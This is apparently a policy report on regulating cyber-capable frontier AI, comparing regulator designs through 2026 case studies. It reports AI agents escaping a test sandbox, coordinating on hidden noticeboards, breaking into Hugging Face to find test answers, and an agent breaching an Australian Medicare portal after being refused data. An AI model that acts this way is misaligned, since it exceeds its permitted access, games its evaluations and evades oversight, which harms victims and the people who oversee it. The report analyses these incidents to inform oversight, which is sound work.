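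**A duty to share information** is the least demanding arrangement and does not require the regulators to agree. The AI regulator would have to tell the medicines, finance and transport regulators about the false checks within, say, three days, and each would decide how to use its existing powers. Those regulators should have the same duty to the AI regulator. If a hospital found the model fabricating dose checks, its regulator would tell the AI regulator, which could look for the same fault in a bank's fraud checks.

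The EU already has part of this, since national authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information about a model. But they have to know there is something to ask about, and a hospital regulator in this example would not. An automatic duty to send warnings avoids that problem, although a busy regulator may still not read them. Each copy of a warning could also be stolen, so the AI regulator should describe the fault and the conditions in which it appears, but withhold any method of exploiting it.

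The duty would also need an exception for reports that developers make to AISI in confidence, or developers may stop making them. Even so, a government could introduce the duty well before deciding which regulator should lead, and the regulators would soon discover which warnings none of them was responsible for handling.

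## Who should oversee cyber-capable systems?

A regulator of cyber-capable systems has to guard what it learns, because a warning that a model can break into a power company's network is also useful to anyone who wants to attack the company. This is less of a concern with a warning that a model fabricates dose checks, which is useful mainly to people who want to prevent the fault. The regulator also cannot get all the information it needs from the developer.

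Industrial safety methods mostly assume that nobody wants the accident. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but attackers look for weaknesses that nobody has checked for. A cyber-capable system can do harm because a customer misuses it, because a thief copies its files, or because it acts without permission. Past accidents are a poor guide to any of these risks. Such systems also help defenders find and fix flaws, so a regulator that kept them all off the market would weaken defenders as well as attackers.

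In Britain, the people who know what hostile states and criminal gangs can do tend to work for the intelligence agency GCHQ, including its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rather than for regulators. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cannot act on theft or espionage alone. A sector regulator could test a model without knowing which foreign group was trying to steal it. A health regulator can make hospitals improve their defences but cannot change the model.

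### What the tests found in 2026

The best public evidence comes from simulated networks that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

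A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. A regulator that licensed models based on their scores would need many more runs, or it would sometimes treat two equally dangerous models differently.

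A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. But a failed attempt might alert the victim. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

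The trend matters more to a lawmaker than any single score. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

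Most of the SAFE Act's powers would begin 18 months after enactment. Over that time, the length of task would grow as follows:

- Doubling every 8 months: 2^(18/8) = about 5 times
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(18/4.7) = about 14 times

Extrapolating this far is risky, but either figure is a good reason to put test scores in guidance that a regulator can revise every few months rather than in the statute.

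The testers can cause incidents too. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a September statement to Parliament, lists AISI among the organisations whose agents did things their operators had not intended. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July, agents took unauthorised action against real projects and people online in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, and it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. Even so, a government body that tests dangerous models needs someone to inspect it. HSE could investigate if such a test put people in physical danger, though it cannot prosecute a government department under the 1974 Act.

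### Who decided, and by what right

According to Ritchie, Anthropic's executives decided who got early access to Mythos under Project Glasswing after discussions with businesses such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. Starting with companies whose software is widely used was sensible. But Anthropic had the authority to decide only because it owned the model, and a British water company that wanted early access had no official to appeal to.

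Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to ordinary customers (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Three days after its launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company would need a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States.

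An official told Axios that the department acted because another company claimed it could get past Mythos's safeguards. The administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. No public test result shows who was right.

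The US order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. This scope was consistent with export law, which often treats showing sensitive technology to a foreigner as an export, but it was poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have remained a lawful customer, while a British hospital's security team or, on a plain reading, AISI's testers would have needed a licence. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

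The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* says the order is, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

OpenAI made the third decision itself. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. In the framework's 2025 version, that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at that level also require safeguards during development, which makes it one of the few thresholds that affect training. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later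 but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Authority | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic | Ownership of the model | No regulator had to approve it |
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | AISI and Anthropic | Agreement | Either of them |
| Restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US commerce secretary | Export controls | Anthropic could only apply for licences or contest the order |
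| Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and its release | OpenAI | Its own framework | No regulator had to approve either |

Commerce could probably have restricted Mythos Preview or Astra in the same way, so the companies were not entirely free to decide for themselves. But none of these decisions went through a body that had published tests for cyber danger and a duty to explain its rulings. The British government had a say only in AISI's tests, although the other three decisions could all affect the security of British networks.

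### One regulator for safety and security

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) shows how a safety regulator can also oversee protection against espionage and theft. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a civil nuclear site must have an ONR-approved security plan that covers computers and sensitive information as well as fences and guards. The government gives ONR and the operators a classified description of the attackers a site must withstand, so ONR can judge whether the plan is good enough without gathering its own intelligence.

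ONR also decides on security clearances for people in the industry. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who discloses information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site, intending that result or reckless about it, can go to prison for up to seven years.

ONR has enforced its rules despite this secrecy. It prosecuted the company that runs Sellafield for cyber security failings between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty, and in October 2024 a court fined it £332,500, an amount that would not worry a frontier AI developer. The public learned that the site had broken its own security plan for years and that ONR had found no evidence of a successful attack, but not which machines were vulnerable. That is about the right amount of detail for an AI regulator to publish in a similar case.

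Having one regulator oversee both safety and security helps most where the two conflict. A locked door may keep out a thief but trap a worker in a fire, and a single regulator can make the operator find a door that keeps thieves out and lets workers escape. An AI developer faces a similar conflict when outside researchers ask for close access to an unreleased model. They might find a dangerous fault, but each extra person with access could leak the model. Separate safety and security regulators might give the developer opposite instructions.

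HSE has also overseen civil nuclear security, through inspectors who joined it from the trade department in 2007 and stayed until ONR became independent in 2014. A cross-industry body can therefore hold state secrets if it has a security-cleared unit and doesn't circulate that unit's files to all its inspectors.

The nuclear system fits training and internal deployment fairly well. ONR's methods could cover theft of the model's files, the loyalty of staff who can switch off safeguards, and the security of the computers. They do not cover a product that thousands of outsiders use remotely. Vetting would also be harder, because frontier developers hire worldwide. A regulator could limit vetting to people able to copy a whole model or remove its restrictions, probably a small part of the workforce.

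### Many cyber regulators and one technical adviser

Britain protects most of its essential services differently. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure must secure the systems their services depend on. Twelve regulators enforce the rules in their own sectors, according to *Summary of the Bill*, the government's guide to its planned reform. The NCSC gives them and the operators technical advice but does not issue fines. This is point-of-use regulation with a shared expert. It deals with much of the expertise problem because the Drinking Water Inspectorate, for example, does not have to track foreign hackers itself.

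The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen the system. The regulators would include:

- Ofcom, for data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for itself
- the Information Commissioner's Office, for medium and large companies that manage other organisations' computer systems
- the energy department and Ofgem together, for companies that remotely control large amounts of household electricity demand

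Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* adds that regulators could designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. A frontier developer might qualify if enough hospitals depended on its model. A British data centre large enough for frontier training would easily pass Ofcom's threshold. But the law is mainly meant to keep essential services running, so Ofcom would assess whether an attacker could shut the data centre down. It would have no obvious reason to assess whether the model inside could attack somebody else.

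Operators would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that the duty would cover incidents that compromised a system without interrupting the service. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) reports that the original text would also let a minister direct regulators and the organisations they oversee to take particular measures against a threat to national security.

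The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December.

One of those amendments is a clause to help ministers learn how AI cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and detailed regulations would follow. Ministers proposed the clause a week after the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) in October. That paper said the government would consider using the Bill against loss of control, and that the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

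People disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that it lets the government gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control", and leaves reporting of near misses voluntary. Miller works for an AI security company, which has an interest in more monitoring.

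The two readings are compatible, since a power can be far-reaching but apply to few events. When the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. On either reading, the power is much closer to an investigator's than to a licence.

Lord Clement-Jones wanted a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene against a malfunctioning or weaponised model. The government refused, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* adds the government's other argument, that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This is true of an attacker abroad, but less convincing for an AI agent running out of control in a British data centre. Moreover,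 five months earlier an American minister had shut two models down worldwide with a letter.

Recent attacks support the Bill's emphasis on defence. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions announced a disruption, which turned out to be a cyberattack. Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns that this is not a completed forensic finding. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

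These recent attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, though the NCSC thinks AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Licensing frontier developers would do little about attackers who use older models that anyone can download, whereas requiring operators to fix known flaws promptly would help against attacks using either older or frontier models. But operators cannot see what developers are about to train. The attack on the pensions department also shows a gap in the 2018 Regulations, which do not cover benefit payments as an essential service.

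### Leaving it to the security agencies

The United States has given its security officials more influence over frontier models, but the law does not clearly put any of them in charge. An executive order of June 2026 provided for tests of the most advanced models before release. Axios reports that the scheme is voluntary and explicitly avoids licensing. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, feared that licensing would let the largest developers capture their regulator. Tam also describes the framework for federal cyber evaluations as voluntary. Within two weeks of the order, however, the Commerce Department was demanding licences for two named models.

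The testing body, CAISI, is civilian, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the US equivalent of GCHQ, helped write October's voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent significantly exceeds its limits without being told to. The guidance is mainly for training and evaluation, the stages that product law covers worst. The director of national intelligence also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

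Security agencies have several strengths for overseeing cyber-capable systems. They know who is trying to steal models, have secure buildings and engineers with security clearances, and are used to responding at any hour. They could also tell a developer that a foreign government had already broken into its network, which no safety inspector could discover from a safety case.

Their conflict of purpose is at least as serious as the Commerce Department's, because some of them also attack other countries' networks. The NSA reportedly knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. After someone stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, the WannaCry attack of May 2017 used the flaw and forced the NHS to cancel thousands of appointments. An agency that found a powerful new hacking ability in an unreleased model would have a similar reason to keep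 it secret, and perhaps to ask the developer not to train it away.

GCHQ has a published process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use. An AI regulator would want a stricter process, because a model's dangerous ability is harder to fix than a software flaw.

### Who sees the secret findings?

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the NSA and the US standards institute, try to use the agencies' knowledge without putting the agencies in charge. They point out that FINRA's examinations of stockbrokers have never produced a national security secret, but tests of frontier models inevitably will.

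They propose a small, cleared group within the intelligence community. It would use what the agencies know about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. They would also fix three levels of disclosure from the start, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. Applied to a model that had just completed a simulated attack, the levels might work like this:

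- **Public:** a rating, such as "able to attack weakly defended company networks", and any limits on release
- **Confidential to the developer:** which safeguards failed and in what conditions
- **Classified:** which real systems the model could probably defeat, and what hostile states are known to be attempting

AISI's publication of its Mythos scores suggests that the public level can be quite informative. Readers learned how many steps the model completed and what the test left out, but nothing that would help them carry out an attack.

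The levels leave out some people who need to know. A power company can do little with a rating, but it has no right to the developer's confidential results and may have nobody cleared to read the classified ones. It needs a fourth kind of notice saying what to fix and how soon. In Britain the NCSC could write this notice and the twelve cyber regulators could deliver it. Sharing with allied governments is harder. Nguyen and colleagues think an American body would have to win over governments including those of South Korea and Japan. But Telecompaper reports that the British Bill would restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which would exclude both countries.

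Some people worry that safety bodies will receive only the rating. An AI regulator might then have to approve a training run without knowing that a foreign agency had broken into the data centre, or refuse one without being able to say why. Such a refusal would be hard to defend if the developer appealed. British civil courts can hear secret evidence without one side present, while a security-cleared advocate represents that side's interests, but a company facing a loss of billions would reasonably dislike this procedure.

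Civil liberties groups and many researchers would instead fear that the regulator becomes part of the security state. Officials could classify an embarrassing mistake as easily as a dangerous one. Outside scientists could not check the tests, and engineers who wanted to publish would work elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that the regulator could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies without their legal protections. They also warn against avoiding secret work altogether, since the country might then learn from an adversary what its own models can do.

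What the regulator can learn about security threats depends mostly on who employs the staff with security clearances. If they work for an intelligence agency, the agency decides what the regulator is told. If they work for the regulator, as security inspectors do at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the official who can stop a training run can read the evidence for stopping it. The agencies could still withhold information, so the law should require them to tell the regulator about any threat to a licensed developer and allow a judge or a parliamentary committee to check afterwards whether they did.

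The law should also make any decision to classify a model's abilities as secret expire after perhaps six months, unless the regulator renews it with written reasons. If cyber abilities double every five months or so, other developers will soon match the classified abilities, and secrecy will then mostly keep hospitals and water companies from learning about them.

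## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach under each design

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Enough is now public about the breach to work out how regulators would have responded under each of the three designs.

### What happened

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company had switched off its models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI never intended to sell, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

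OpenAI had several warnings. By 26 May, agents in earlier runs had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages on an improvised noticeboard inside the company's systems, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June an alert led security staff to similar activity, but they decided not to stop the test because they did not think they had to. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were.

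The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found the noticeboard and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July OpenAI realised its own agents were probably the intruders, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and announced a further training pause on 18 August.

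OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR, a research group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither includes the warning in May. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so nearly everything the public knows about the company's decisions comes from the company.

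### Five questions for each design

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to run the test. The table compares the law in force in July 2026 with what the main proposals would add. The HSE entries assume OpenAI had run the same test in Britain.

| Question | Status | Cross-industry body | Sector regulator | Point-of-use regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had jurisdiction beforehand? | In force | OSHA, for danger to OpenAI's staff; HSE, for danger to anyone's health or safety | California's emergency office, to receive reports; the EU's AI Office, though lawyers dispute its reach | Nobody, over the test |
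| | Proposed | A specialist unit in HSE | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Wider powers over the organisations that agents might attack |
| What duty applied to the test? | In force | Protect staff (OSHA); protect the public so far as is reasonably practicable (HSE) | Follow a published safety framework (California); reduce systemic risks (EU) | Only the general law, such as public nuisance |
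| | Proposed | Specific containment rules | Government safety standards or licence conditions | Potential victims must secure their own networks |
| Did the test need permission? | In force | No | No | No |
| | Proposed | Yes, if the rules require a safety case for tests as well as training | Yes, if a licence covers tests; no, if it covers only release | No |
| Who had to be told, and how fast? | In force | Nobody, because the breach injured nobody | California within 15 days, but not about evaluations; the European Commission "without undue delay" | Depends on the victim's own sector |
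| | Proposed | HSE, including about near misses | The new regulator, for critical incidents | Regulated victims must send a first notice within 24 hours |
| Who could order a stop? | In force | A court, for danger to staff (OSHA); an HSE inspector, for a risk of serious personal injury | Nobody until the Commission gained powers over models on 2 August | A court, if someone sued |
| | Proposed | An HSE inspector, for breach of the containment rules | The commerce secretary | Each regulator, for uses in its own field |

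HSE would have had difficulty because stolen code is not an injury. It would have had to argue that agents able to enter a defended network might have entered a hospital's instead. That argument is reasonable, but an inspector might well have hesitated to use it on 7 July to stop a test whose agents were trying to cheat. Britain's accident-reporting rules would not have helped, because they cover dangerous occurrences such as collapsing cranes but not computer breaches.

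California had a law written for frontier developers, but it did not require a report either. A senior official in the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Because companies run some tests to see whether a model will deceive them, the exclusion is sensible while the model is inside its sandbox, but it makes no sense once the model is inside another company's network.

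The EU came closer. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the incident before the public knew, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. But the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August, 20 days after the breach ended. It sent its first binding requests for information to AI companies on 29 August (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient.

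Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests before release. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that a Commission official believes the Act does cover them, and that the Commission has so far found no breach of the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

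The American bills have a similar gap. The MONITOR Act's release licence would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A training licence would have covered the model's training but not necessarily a later test of what it had learned. Any permission system for frontier AI should therefore explicitly cover evaluations, particularly those run with safeguards off.

### Could a regulator have prevented it?

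OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Suppose the law had required developers to report any escape from a sandbox, whether or not it did harm. With New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one, reports of the three warnings would have been due on these dates:

| What OpenAI noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
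|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet | 29 May, 43 days before the breach began | 10 June, 31 days before |
| 27 June: agents use an internal server to communicate and move around the network | 30 June, 11 days before | 12 July, during the breach |
| 5 July: agents have taken control of the server | 8 July, 3 days before | 20 July, a week after it ended |

The definition of an incident matters more here than the deadline, because no deadline would have helped if the rule required reports only after serious harm. If the rule had also covered near misses, even the slower deadline would have given a regulator a month's notice of the first escape.

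A report still has to reach someone who can act on it. The best opportunity to act was probably the restart on 7 July. A condition like ONR's rule on restarting reactors would have required OpenAI to ask for consent before resuming its tests.

The regulator might well have allowed the restart. OpenAI could have shown that it had removed the shared password, blocked the route the agents used and told the software's maker about the flaw. If OpenAI's leaders did not see why the noticeboard mattered, their application would probably have said little about it. A regulator that only read the application might have approved the restart, while one with staff inside the company might have heard from the team that had seen the agents' messages in May.

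Some of the evidence was also outside OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as another noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, though the Commission would not say when. The owner of a vandalised wiki has no obvious regulator to complain to. A single AI regulator would have an advantage over point-of-use regulators here, because it could have collected such complaints and noticed that they resembled what was happening inside OpenAI.

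State senator Scott Wiener said after the breach that SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said this, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Mission Local reports that the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Audits might have exposed the weak containment, but a shutdown switch would have added little, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test on 27 June and chose not to.

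OpenAI has since changed that rule. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to design an alarm for a known incident. Any of the three kinds of regulator could make the 30-minute rule compulsory if its law covered the test.

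### The authorities that stepped in afterwards

Several American authorities asserted jurisdiction after the breach. By 1 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states were asking for information about the hack (CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). None of these authorities specialises in containing AI models. OpenAI may have to answer many of the same questions several times, yet no authority is responsible for approving its next test.

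Bonta sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta's public nuisance suit is the closest anyone has come to applying a general duty to the breach. Like Britain's 1974 Act, public nuisance can apply to whoever creates a danger, even if no specific rule covers it. The suit also avoids HSE's difficulty because Bonta does not have to limit it to physical injury. But he is acting four months later and through a court.

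OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Under a general duty, a developer could similarly argue that it had followed common practice.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation:

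- One violation for each incident: 80 × $2,500 = $200,000
- One for each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face: 700 × $2,500 = $1.75 million

Either sum would be negligible for OpenAI. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, which would matter much more. If the court agreed, a judge would be setting containment rules for one company, a task better suited to a regulator with engineers.

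### The Medicare portal

A second case affected a foreign government. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

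TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Documents tabled in parliament show that nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon, and that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach for nine days (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

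The delay had three parts:

- Before OpenAI noticed: 54 days
- Before OpenAI told Australia: 30 days
- Before the news reached the prime minister's office: 9 days

A 72-hour reporting rule would have cut the middle part to three days and the total from 93 days to 66. It would not have shortened the first part, because the deadline starts only when the intrusion is discovered. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government might have shortened it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

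OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the breach, but took a month to tell Australia. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion and its staff could match their evidence with OpenAI's. Still, it suggests that victims who have not noticed anything may wait longest to be told.

A regulator for AI alone would not necessarily have solved this. An American one might have received OpenAI's report but had no duty to pass it to Canberra. Governments agreed a treaty to address this problem for nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident whose radiation could affect them, and each country names a contact point that can receive warnings at any hour. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, whatever kind of regulator each country has. Australia's government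 plans an AI safety law for 2027, which could at least name the country's contact point.

### What depended on the choice of regulator

In both cases, regulators mainly lacked legal powers. If the law had allowed it, HSE, ONR or the US Commerce Department could each have demanded a report of the first escape, required consent for the restart or ordered a stop. Regulators also lacked powers over investigations. METR wants independent researchers to have deep access after such incidents so they can trace the root causes, which it says could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). This time, OpenAI decided what METR could examine because no regulator had stepped in to do so.

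HSE would have needed a new statute to act against code theft that put nobody's health at risk, whereas a sector regulator's law could have covered such theft from the start. A sector regulator would also have been more likely to employ people who understood why agents leaving each other notes was alarming. Point-of-use regulators would have had no role in the test, though they could have made the organisations that agents might attack harder to break into.

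These conclusions rest on a breach that hurt nobody, at a company that eventually published a long account of its mistakes. A more secretive developer might have told the authorities nothing, and KQED points out that silence from other companies doesn't mean they have had no escapes. The case also can't show how many harmless tests a stricter regulator would have stopped. Estimating that would require records of similar alerts that came to nothing, which the developers hold.
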